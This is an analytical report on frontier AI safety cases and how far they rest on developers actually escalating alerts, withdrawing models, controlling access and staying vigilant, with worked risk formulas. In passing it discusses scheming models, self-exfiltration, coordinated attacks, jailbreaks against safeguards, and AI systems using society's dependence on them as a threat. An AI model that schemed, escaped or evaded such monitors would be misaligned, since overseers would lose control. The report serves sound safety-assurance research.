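# The assumption in frontier AI safety cases that developers will follow their own procedures

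## What does a safety case assume about the people who run the system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer then looks for flaws in it, and a board or a regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the burden of proof is on the writer, because the reader starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

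The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways adopted them after their own disasters in the 1980s, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The reasoning was that a regulator should set the goal and let the operator show how it meets it, since the operator knows its own machinery best and detailed rules soon become outdated in a fast-moving industry. This reasoning applies easily to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and since 2024 researchers and some developers have been drafting safety cases for it.

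Those drafts focus mostly on the model and what it can or cannot do, but much of the safety depends on people. Someone has to read the alert, believe it, and call a person who can withdraw the product. That person then has to withdraw it, perhaps in the week of a big launch. A safety case that relies on these steps depends on a prediction about how an organisation will behave, whether or not it includes any argument for that prediction.

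### The parts of a safety case

A safety case might make a modest claim, such as that a trained reviewer looks at every flagged account within a day. Buhl and colleagues include a similar arrangement in their illustration of a safety case, in which an AI assistant monitors how people use a model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. They list this as part of the system's description but don't specify what the member of staff does next.

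A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and a large one usually breaks into smaller ones. Here there are at least three: the flag reaches a queue that somebody watches, a reviewer opens it within the day, and the reviewer knows enough to tell a would-be poisoner from a chemistry student. Evidence is whatever the developer offers in support of the claim. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the developer planted 200 fake violations over one week, and the log shows that a reviewer closed every one within 19 hours. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. In this case, the developer has to justify using a log of one past week to support a claim about every future week.

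An assumption is a statement that the argument needs but does not support, for example that the company will keep the review team at its present size. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, represents assumptions as ovals marked with the letter A. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Every argument has to stop somewhere, and according to *Goal structuring notation*, a guide from Adelard, which sells software for drawing these diagrams, an assumption can also mark a question that someone else is dealing with. Under the standard, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument underneath it, and the writer need not repeat it lower down. This matters a lot for claims about people, because dozens of claims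 can depend on a single oval near the top that reads "staff follow the response procedure", even if none of them mentions it.

Defeaters are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort them by what they attack. A defeater can rebut the claim, for example if last month's real flags waited three days. It can undermine the evidence, for example if the log records when a reviewer opened a ticket and not whether anyone read it. Or it can undercut the step from the evidence to the claim. This last kind deserves the most attention when the claim is about people, since reviewers who know that a trial is running may behave better than usual. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method that Barrett and colleagues use, makes the active search for defeaters a core part of the work, to counter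 the writer's own confirmation bias.

In a higher-stakes worked example from the same paper, the claim is that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. This rests on smaller claims that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that staff revise the safety case, and that the system goes offline within a day of the main safety claim turning out false. The steps add up to seven days only if staff carry them out one after another with no gaps, so Barrett and colleagues state that condition as a separate claim. They support the shutdown step with a successful test of an emergency protocol and a further claim that the test resembled real conditions. They also list a defeater for this step, which is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure.

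The example is hypothetical, and its writers say it is not a strong argument. But they note that to judge the shutdown claim, an evaluator has to forecast whether an AI company's executives really would take a product down, given what they would lose by doing so, and that no test of the model helps with this forecast.

### Evidence about the product, the process and the organisation

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adopts an earlier definition of assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds or will hold. Product assurance is evidence about the system itself, such as the share of planted violations that the monitor catches. Process assurance is evidence about how people built, tested, changed and ran the system, including the review procedure and its log. Organisational assurance is evidence that the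 organisation has the people, authority, incentives and habits to keep its processes working, for example that someone is on duty on Sundays and that a reviewer can suspend a large customer without first asking the sales department.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for safety arguments about automated vehicles. It takes the categories of product and process from the car industry's safety standards, and puts safety culture and staff training under process. It notes that other writers in the field make the developer's trustworthiness a separate claim alongside the argument about risk. A separate claim works better here, because a company can have an excellent process on paper and little incentive to follow it.

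Safety engineers have good reason to prefer evidence about the product. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* ranks kinds of argument by merit. Formal proof and repeatable measurement come first, followed by statistical analysis and then independent review. Indirect arguments come last, with "process followed, staff competence" as the examples. This ranking is reasonable for showing that a valve will close. But formal proof cannot show that a manager will order the valve closed, so anyone arguing for that claim has to use lower-ranked kinds of argument.

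Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, and that showing adherence to a design standard or a testing routine is not enough. They also count policies, governance structures and incident response plans as possible evidence, so their demand is better read as requiring that evidence about process and organisation be relevant to outcomes. A response plan by itself mostly shows that the plan exists. Buhl and colleagues also mention exercises in which staff have to carry out the plan, which provide rather more evidence about the outcome.

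Habli and colleagues think that work on frontier AI has focused too much on the model, examining its capabilities apart from any particular deployment. They quote the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which wrote in a report that frontier safety cases should "make arguments about more than just the technical system". The notation allows this, since SCSC defines an assurance case, the broader category that includes safety cases, as an argument about a "system, service or organisation".

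### Four duties and three ways to fail at them

Where safety depends on the developer's conduct, a safety case mainly assumes that the developer will perform four duties. The first is escalation, which means getting a warning to someone with the power to act while there is still time. The second is incident response. The developer must do what it promised within the time the argument allows, even if that means withdrawing a profitable product. The third is access control, which means letting no more people and programs use, alter or copy the model than the safety case states. The fourth is vigilance, which requires a reviewer to examine the thousandth alert as carefully as the first, even if all the earlier ones were false alarms.

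The flagged account involves all of them. A reviewer has to pay attention, recognise a serious case and escalate it, somebody has to suspend the account, and the suspended user has to stay out. Vigilance is perhaps the hardest of these to justify assuming, since it can fade without anyone disobeying an instruction.

An organisation may be unable to perform a duty it intends to perform, for example because nobody works on Sundays or the reviewers lack permission to suspend an account. It may also have a large enough team but skip the step, as when managers borrow half the team for a product launch and reviews fall behind. Or management may change the rule from "within a day" to "within three working days", and the reviewers then meet the new deadline every time.

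People can skip a step in good faith and with good judgement. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care nurses whose written procedure requires a prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurses may go ahead on the understanding that the prescription will follow. Safety researchers call this the gap between work as imagined and work as done. The adjustment helps the ward to function, but anyone who writes a safety case from the procedure manual will give a slightly inaccurate description of how the ward works.

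A changed rule is the easiest failure to miss, because an auditor who compares the log with the procedure finds perfect adherence even though the claim in the safety case has become false. Buhl and colleagues ask writers to specify which changes to the system or its deployment the case covers and which require an updated case. Their examples are technical or commercial, such as further fine-tuning or wider access, but by the same logic a change to the review deadline should also trigger an update.

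Each failure calls for different evidence. A drill, like the emergency test in the example from Barrett and colleagues, shows that staff are able to shut the system down. It shows much less about whether they would do so with revenue at stake, which is the concern their defeater raises. Evidence of practice has to come from ordinary operation, so Loba and colleagues suggest reviews to confirm that people follow the processes the company has defined. Even several years of clean records are weak evidence of whether management will keep the rule next year. To judge that, a reader would want to know who can change the rule and whose agreement they need.

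### Stated, unstated and supported assumptions

Much of the published work on frontier AI safety cases consists of sketches, which are outlines, often for a hypothetical developer, of what a full case could look like. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a sketch as a best guess at the argument for a particular system, and a template as a rough argument that others can fill in. It recommends writing both because, at the time, nobody knew how to produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Several of the founding documents date only from 2024, according to the reference list of *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They include three sketches from the AI developer Anthropic and a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to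 cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

A safety case sketch is allowed to have gaps, but how much trouble a gap causes depends partly on whether the reader can see it. An unstated assumption is one that the conclusion needs but the case never mentions. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that safety arguments in prose often contain unstated assumptions. It recommends diagrams partly for that reason, but adds that reviewers still find omissions harder to spot than faults in what is there. Other assumptions are only half stated. One developer wrote in its safety policy that safety cases require many assumptions, but referred readers to other papers instead of listing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer 50% on that criterion.

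When a safety case states an assumption, reviewers can at least challenge it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model includes the premise that people under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A six-person team reviewed that case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found no worked examples or data behind the premise, only a short comparison with how companies oversee their employees. A later case, for a developer called RobotCorp, originally included the same premise, but it was withdrawn because no measurement could count against it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that the replacement claim leaves a blank for the share of attempts by a specified kind of adversary that the checks detect, at a false-alarm rate the developers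 can work with. This is an improvement, but the claim remains unsupported until somebody measures that share.

The UK Ministry of Defence holds that a project should gradually replace its assumptions with evidence from testing and analysis. In the example of the flagged account, a safety case that leaves the assumption unstated moves on as soon as the monitor raises a flag, as if flagging an account were the same as reviewing it. A safety case that states the assumption includes "a reviewer examines every flag within a day" in an oval. A writer who means to support the statement later can instead draw it as a claim with a hollow diamond underneath, which marks a line of argument not yet developed. To support the claim, the writer replaces the diamond with several months of logs from ordinary weeks, the staffing figures for the last two launches, and the name of the person who has to agree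 before anyone lengthens the deadline.

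## Where do the published sketches rely on the developer doing what it says?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest frameworks for AI safety cases, counts people and governance procedures as parts of the system, along with AI models and ordinary software. It calls the whole arrangement a "macrosystem". Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment. Under this definition, a contractor who stops reviewing flagged outputs is a faulty component, just as broken flagging software would be.

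Clymer and colleagues adapt their method from frameworks such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a system could fail. A developer first describes the macrosystem and its setting, then lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the macrosystem into subsystems, which are small groups of AI models, people and software, and estimates the risk from each subsystem alone and from several acting together. The method could cover people, but the failures the paper works through are failures of AI. A model copies itself off the company's servers, many copies attack at once, or a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) spreads from one model to the next. The paper does not work through human failures, such as contractors falling behind on their work.

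The developer's conduct matters mainly in the third step, which covers every claim that does not depend on how the AI behaves. One such claim is that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. Another is that outsiders will not steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Whether a theft succeeds depends on the thieves' abilities and the developer's security practices, so Clymer and colleagues suggest that third-party auditors test the developer's defences by attacking them. That would be good evidence for access control, one of the four duties. Access control suits this kind of test best because an auditor can try to break in at any ordinary time, whereas nobody can stage a realistic decision to withdraw a company's main product.

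Even the simplest argument in Clymer and colleagues' framework, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, can depend on these duties once the model is on the market. Users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, for instance by building software around it that lets it work through long tasks. Clymer and colleagues say a developer can deal with this by showing a wide margin of safety, or by watching for such advances and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. Withdrawal works only if nobody has stolen the weights. The second route therefore depends on the developer's vigilance, incident response and access control, even though the claim seems to be only about the model.

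### Withdrawing every system after one attempt

The framework depends most heavily on incident response for estimating risk. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million subsystems and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the risk is about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because a developer would notice failed attempts and react to them. Their term for how the developer reacts is "response policy."

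To keep the reasoning clear they choose a policy that they describe as relatively extreme. If the developer observes one clear and competent attempt at a catastrophe, it withdraws all of its AI systems until evaluators have approved its safety case again. The risk then has two factors. One is the probability that any competent attempt occurs while the systems are in use. The other is the probability that, if so, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent of each other, the second factor is

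P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

and it no longer matters how many subsystems there are. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts are not really independent, because an AI system that fails without anyone noticing may learn something about the safeguards.

For the formula to hold, "caught" has to mean that somebody recognises the attempt for what it is and reports it to a person with the authority to act, and that this person withdraws everything before another copy tries again. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating P(caught) by placing AI systems in test environments and recording how often the safeguards catch them. This test doesn't measure escalation or withdrawal, and the formula has no separate term for an attempt that the monitor catches and the company plays down.

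They support the policy with a forecast that developers "will likely respond" to failed attempts. They expect real policies to be more complex, and mention withdrawing only some systems or using more computing power for monitoring. A promise of one of these milder responses would be easier for a developer to make and for a reader to believe, but the simple formula would no longer apply.

A later passage in *Safety Cases* gives a further reason for doubt. Clymer and colleagues imagine AI systems so integral to hospitals, electricity grids and food supply that shutting them down would cause great damage. They worry that the systems could use this as a threat, but a developer with customers like these would hesitate to withdraw everything even if no system made a threat.

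One of their recommendations would make the argument depend less on what the developer's executives choose to do. They want auditors, ideally third parties, to check continuously whether a safety case still holds, and they want the certification revoked at once if it does not. Escalation would matter as much as before, because the auditors would still need to hear about the attempt.

### One month to correct a deployment

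*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what a developer would do after release. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts only attempts that the novice works on for more than two weeks. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, *T*.

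It begins with a red team, a group of people whom it pays to get past the safeguards. They try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time they spend on evasion. It then feeds these times into a model of risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the probability that a novice succeeds after investing time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to invest. Safeguards lower the risk by making success take longer. If a novice would need ten weeks with an unprotected assistant and six more to get past the safeguards, success takes sixteen weeks, and some novices will give up before then. The developer calculates the assistant's own contribution to the risk by subtracting the risk that would exist with no assistant.

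That estimate can go out of date quickly, because far more people look for jailbreaks after release than before it. The developer therefore adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps the red team working throughout the deployment, with time to search for months and money to buy jailbreaks on the dark web. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed *T*, the developer improves the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant within that time.

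In the safety case, this last policy becomes claim C2.1, that developers will correct deployments within one month of identifying risk above the threshold. The claim depends on escalation, since the red team's discovery has to reach somebody who can restrict access, and on incident response. The only evidence listed for it is a reference to the section that sets out the policies.

Other claims get much more support. Five lines of evidence back the claim that the red team is competent, has enough resources and has good reasons to try hard. One is that its members have no other incentive, such as equity in the company, that might distort their work. This is sensible, but the executives who would have to restrict access probably do own equity, and nothing under C2.1 addresses their incentives.

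Clymer and colleagues (2025) call the one-month period arbitrary and use it to stand in for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. To test whether a month would be short enough, they simulate many deployments in which novices start their attempts at different times. At some point in each simulation, a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on any request) appears and the safeguards stop working completely. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that acts within one month would do so before then.

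This is useful evidence about how fast attackers could exploit a failure, but not about how fast the developer would correct one. Clymer and colleagues say that if no technical fix works, the developer still "has the option" to restrict access in time. Having that option does not establish that the developer *will* correct the deployment. Clymer and colleagues also accept that some kinds of harm could follow a jailbreak within days, in which case a month would be too long however reliable the developer was.

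It also matters when the month begins, and the paper gives two versions. In the summary, the developer has a month from identifying that risk is increasing towards the threshold. In the full safety case, it has a month from identifying that risk is above the threshold. Under the second wording, a developer could leave the assistant above the threshold for four weeks and still keep its promise. This is probably just loose drafting, since the policy requires the developer to act on a prediction. But in a real safety case, a manager who wanted to delay would have a reason to prefer the second wording.

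The case also depends on the developer staying vigilant, although this is not one of its claims. The developer retrains its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, and a person reviews the worst incidents and reports the user to the authorities. The tests behind the risk estimate account for the daily retraining. If the developer retrained only once a week during a busy period, novices could use each jailbreak for longer than the tests allowed for, and the estimate would be too low.

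In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers run "drills" of their response to emerging risks before release, so that they can be confident of acting within the planned time. The results of a drill would be direct evidence for C2.1. For example, a developer could report that a red team had planted a new jailbreak on a Friday evening and that staff had restricted access by the following Wednesday. As written, the safety case does not list drills among its evidence, so they do not support the claim.

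### Keeping the safeguards in place

Claim C3 of the same safety case is that the developer's safeguards will stay in place or improve throughout the deployment. This depends partly on access control, because someone with the necessary permissions could turn off a filter or exempt a customer from it. The evidence is another reference to the developer's procedural commitments and a statement that no actor outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

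That statement is plausible, but it leaves out the people who could most easily remove a safeguard. Without any malice, an engineer might turn off a filter because it slows the product down or keeps blocking a legitimate research project, or a manager might approve an exception for a month and forget to end it.

Claim C2 is that the assistant will not pose a risk above the threshold *if* the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedural policies. To conclude that the risk will stay below the threshold, the developer has to establish both conditions. C3 covers the safeguards, but there is no claim at the same level that the developer will follow its policies.

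C2.1, which says that the developer will act within a month, does not fill the gap because it supports C2, and C2 already assumes that the developer follows its policies. Under that assumption, the policy is good evidence for C2.1, because a developer that follows a one-month rule acts within a month. But the assumption itself still needs support. The obvious fix is to add a separate claim, next to C2 and C3, that the developer will follow its procedural policies. The writer would then have to support that claim with evidence beyond the policies themselves.

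Clymer and colleagues at least state the condition, so a reader can find the gap by comparing C2 with C3. They present the case as an example of how to connect safeguard tests to deployment decisions, and they focus mostly on the tests.

### Taking a system offline

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument starts from the model's lack of ability but ends up depending on much the same promises from the developer as the previous template. For conventional attacks, the developer identifies the easiest ways the model could help an attacker and tests whether it can do the tasks involved. The developer cannot design tests for novel attacks, which nobody has thought of yet, so it has to watch what happens after release and respond.

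Claim C2.2, which covers novel attacks, therefore rests on three kinds of evidence about the developer. The first is evidence that it adequately monitors both the model's use and cyber threats in general, probably with help from specialist firms and government authorities. The second is evidence that it will revise the safety case if the monitoring uncovers a new risk. The third is evidence that it will respond effectively, including when a major risk emerges quickly. Although the safety case's title describes it as an argument about inability, it also depends on the developer's vigilance, escalation and incident response.

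The supporting documents for the last two are a revision protocol and an emergency protocol. The emergency protocol describes the procedure and technique for taking the system offline promptly. It can show that the developer knows how to shut the system down, but the template requires evidence that the developer *will* respond. The seven-day shutdown example from Barrett and colleagues also includes a successful test of the protocol.

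Goemans and colleagues raise the defeater that developers face strong incentives against the most extreme responses, such as shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market. They also note that harm could arrive faster than anyone could notice and respond. They answer neither defeater, but say that a comprehensive safety case should specify how the developer deals with each.

Elsewhere in the template, Goemans and colleagues do respond to a defeater with a similar cause, which is that commercial pressure to release the model might lead testers to choose tasks it performs badly on. They suggest that an outside party check the choice of tasks, or that the developer follow a published standard for choosing them. They also accept audits of the developer's internal quality management as indirect evidence that its staff tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. The template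 includes nothing similar for the emergency protocol, though an audit could also examine who has the authority to shut the system down and how the company pays that person.

None of this helps if the developer has released the model's weights to the public. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline, because other people can copy and redistribute it. The safety case would have to anticipate far more before release, since the developer could not correct mistakes afterwards.

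### Ordinary oversight as a premise

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on what the company does every day, whereas the sketches discussed so far depend on what a developer would do after a warning. The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It assumes that the ordinary oversight that keeps staff from causing severe harm would also keep AI from causing it.

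The premise combines two claims. The first is that colleagues notice and escalate odd behaviour, reviewers read the changes that others propose, and nobody has more access than their job requires. Large companies have long practised this kind of oversight, so the claim is easier to believe than a promise to withdraw every product after one incident.

The second claim, that the same oversight will work for AI, is harder to accept without evidence. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 changes a week from colleagues, and the team then starts using an AI system that produces 400. The written procedure may stay the same while each check becomes much shorter. The reviewer also knows the colleagues and knows they have careers to lose, and neither reassurance applies to a model. The safety case's short comparison with employees therefore gives this claim little support.

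Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, from 2024, mentions the developer's conduct mostly as background. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy for models that could, for instance, enable catastrophic misuse or carry out AI research on their own. One sketch checks the model's internal activity for patterns associated with deception, and another examines whether training rewards deception. The third, like other safety cases built on control protocols, restricts where a model can run and has a trusted monitor flag suspicious outputs. Such cases depend on staff keeping to the restrictions and acting on the flags.

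All of the sketches also assume that staff examine the records of failed tests to confirm that the model was really trying, and that the developer avoids training the model against the measurements the safety case relies on. A developer could easily break the second assumption by accident. A product team might notice that the model often triggers a deception detector and train the model until the alerts stop, without finding out whether the deception has stopped. The safety case would then rely on a detector that no longer measured anything useful.

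The sketches list these precautions but give no argument that every team in the company would follow them. The sketches are explicitly hypothetical, and according to their own text, none fully addresses the risk of sabotage by the model.

### What Anthropic has written about its real systems

In 2025 Anthropic tried to make an argument of this kind about a real model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write that the company had never prepared a complete case against the risks of misaligned models, and that they knew of none from any other frontier developer. They call it a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk and doesn't argue that the company had reached a level set in advance. They concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a later catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.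 An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and endorsed that conclusion, with some doubts about the argument.

The report is much more specific than the sketches about who does the monitoring. Anthropic (2025) expected to detect dangerous behaviour largely through its own employees, who routinely report surprising behaviour through feedback buttons and internal chat channels. Automated monitoring, still at a pilot stage, covered a large majority of internal use of its coding tool, and people audited a small part of that use. Staff also reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, and a security team watched for suspicious actions on the company's servers.

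This is evidence of vigilance, although it is Anthropic's own description and gives few figures. But the report also says that employees are especially careful, and more inclined to report problems, in the first few days of using a new model. Presumably they become less careful as the model becomes familiar.

According to the report's very short "Response" section, staff weigh various factors when deciding how much effort to put into investigating strange behaviour. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed project for a major problem, and less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. This is probably how a research company works, but the section gives no deadline, no decision-maker and no finding that would lead the company to withdraw a model. The hypothetical developer in the misuse case makes a much firmer promise.

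Anthropic specified conditions under which it would have to reconsider its conclusions. One is a deployment in which one of the dangerous scenarios clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. Another is a critical safety or security function in which AI does nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reviews that work in enough depth. These conditions are useful because an outsider with access to the company could check them. However, they cover only whether people could notice a problem, not what those people would do next.

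The report also proposes improvements, some of which would reduce the reliance on staff. It suggests automatic monitoring of most internal use, and estimates that this could lower the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also stop the model on rare occasions. The monitor could then act without waiting for a person to read an alert and decide what to do. People would still have to maintain the monitor and leave it switched on.

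According to a summary of the talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) described a six-month analysis that drew on hundreds of people. The analysis found that the usual approach of arguing separately from a model's capabilities, its alignment and the controls around it was inadequate for current models, and that real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. A sketch about an invented developer can be written without asking employees how they actually work.

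Anthropic then made risk reports a regular part of its safety policy. In February 2026 it published the first one under the third version of that policy, covering what its systems could do and the measures it had in place. In its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview that April, Anthropic gave an overall assessment of monitoring and security, separate from its assessment of the model's alignment. The update has a section on interventions that block an action, including classifiers for internal deployments, so by then automatic blocking was part of the company's argument.

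Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This disclosure is directly relevant to claim C3. In the misuse case, the evidence for C3 includes the statement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. That statement could have been true for all eleven months, so it would have given no warning that the filters were off. In the same report, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that publishes such facts about itself gives readers better evidence than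 a sketch can, even when the facts count against the developer.

Anthropic's safety policy also shows why a policy is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be right. But a safety case whose evidence was "see our policy on evaluations" would have read the same before and after the change, so a safety case that cites a policy should at least name the version.

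Version 3.1 of the policy clarifies that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. This freedom is useful in an emergency, but the response policies in the sketches depend on the developer's commitment to act.

Other changes do provide some organisational support. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded the channels through which employees can report possible violations of the policy, under rules that also cover retaliation. It gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These measures help concerns reach someone outside the normal chain of management, as escalation requires. A safety case that relied on them would need to include how often employees have used the channels and what the company did in response.

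The table sets out which duties each argument needs and what its writers offer in support.

| Sketch or report | Duties relied on | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (2024), general framework | Incident response, escalation, access control; vigilance where the developer watches for new dangers | Outside testing of security; a forecast that developers will respond; a recommendation for continuous audits |
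| Clymer and colleagues (2025), misuse safeguards | All four | The developer's own policies; a statement that outsiders are unlikely to remove safeguards; drills recommended in a footnote |
| Goemans and colleagues, cyberattacks | Vigilance, escalation, incident response | Monitoring arrangements; revision and emergency protocols; incentives against withdrawal named as a defeater and left unanswered |
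| Google DeepMind's 2025 scheming case | Vigilance, access control, escalation | A brief comparison with how companies oversee employees |
| Anthropic's three ASL-4 sketches | Access control, vigilance, incident response | Precautions stated without supporting evidence |
| Anthropic, 2025 pilot risk report | Vigilance, escalation, incident response, access control | A description of actual monitoring and security; conditions for reconsidering the conclusions; response left to staff judgement |

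## How much does the conclusion change if procedures are followed only some of the time?

If a developer follows its response policy nine times in ten, the estimated risk may barely change, or it may become six times higher. The size of the change depends mostly on whether the failures are independent or share a cause, and less on how much time the developer has and how many people have to act. The three worked examples below are this report's own. They use or adapt published formulas, but the inputs are invented.

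### Shutting down after a catch

Clymer and colleagues (2024) estimate risk assuming that a developer withdraws all its systems after catching one attempt to cause a catastrophe. Let *s* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the probability that the developer catches it. If neither happens, the attempt fails unnoticed and another one follows. With unlimited independent attempts, their formula gives a risk of *s*/(*s* + *c*).

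Suppose instead that each catch leads to a shutdown only with probability *f*. An attempt then succeeds with probability *s*, causes a shutdown with probability *fc*, and otherwise leaves everything running for the next attempt. Adding up the chances of success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

s + (1 − s − fc)s + (1 − s − fc)²s + … = s / (s + fc)

If *s* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.5, catches are fifty times as common as successes. The risk is then 2.0% if the developer always shuts down after a catch, 2.2% if it does so 90% of the time, 3.8% at 50% and 16.7% at 10%. The developer could ignore half of its catches without quite doubling the risk, because an ignored catch gives the attacker another try, which the developer will probably catch too.

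This reassuring result requires each catch to be a fresh chance to respond. That is roughly true if the reviewer on duty was ill or misread an alert. It is false if the executives have privately decided not to withdraw the product before the end of the quarter, because the twentieth catch then achieves no more than the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company never follows the policy and a 90% chance that it always does. Average adherence is still 90%. But with unlimited attempts and no shutdown, one of them eventually succeeds, so the risk is

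0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%

This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Here, a single decision by management removes all the repeated opportunities to respond. Ten of the 11.8 percentage points come from the possibility that the company won't follow its policy at all, so improving the monitor by raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the total only to 11.0%. To get the total below 3% with the original monitor, a reader would have to be about 99% sure that the company will follow its policy.

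The two figures for 90% adherence, 2.2% and 11.8%, are also the lowest and highest risks that this model allows at that average. Risk rises faster and faster as *f* falls towards zero, so lasting differences in adherence always raise the expected risk above what the average suggests. If a developer reports acting on 90% of last year's alerts, readers therefore also need to know whether the other 10% were spread randomly or mostly concerned the same large customer.

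Unlimited attempts are the harshest case. The gap between scattered and persistent failure is much smaller when there are few attempts:

| Number of attempts | Policy always followed | Each catch has a 90% chance of a shutdown | 10% chance that the policy is never followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 8.1% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 2.2% | 11.8% |

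All these figures assume that somebody makes a competent attempt. If the chance of that is 1%, the overall risk with unlimited attempts rises from about 0.02% to 0.12%. Whether that increase matters depends on the threshold the developer has to meet.

The model probably understates the risk from occasional lapses, because AI systems may learn from failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest giving systems some failed practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed. A developer that catches an attempt but doesn't act on it gives the system this kind of practice. The model also assumes that attempts come one at a time. If a hundred copies of a system each made one independent attempt at once, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, and even a developer that always followed its procedures would shut the copies down too late to prevent it.

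### Small risks and doubtful premises

The calculation with the 10% chance is a special case of a more general one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

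In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's. An AI safety case that relies on a response policy is sound only if the developer follows that policy.

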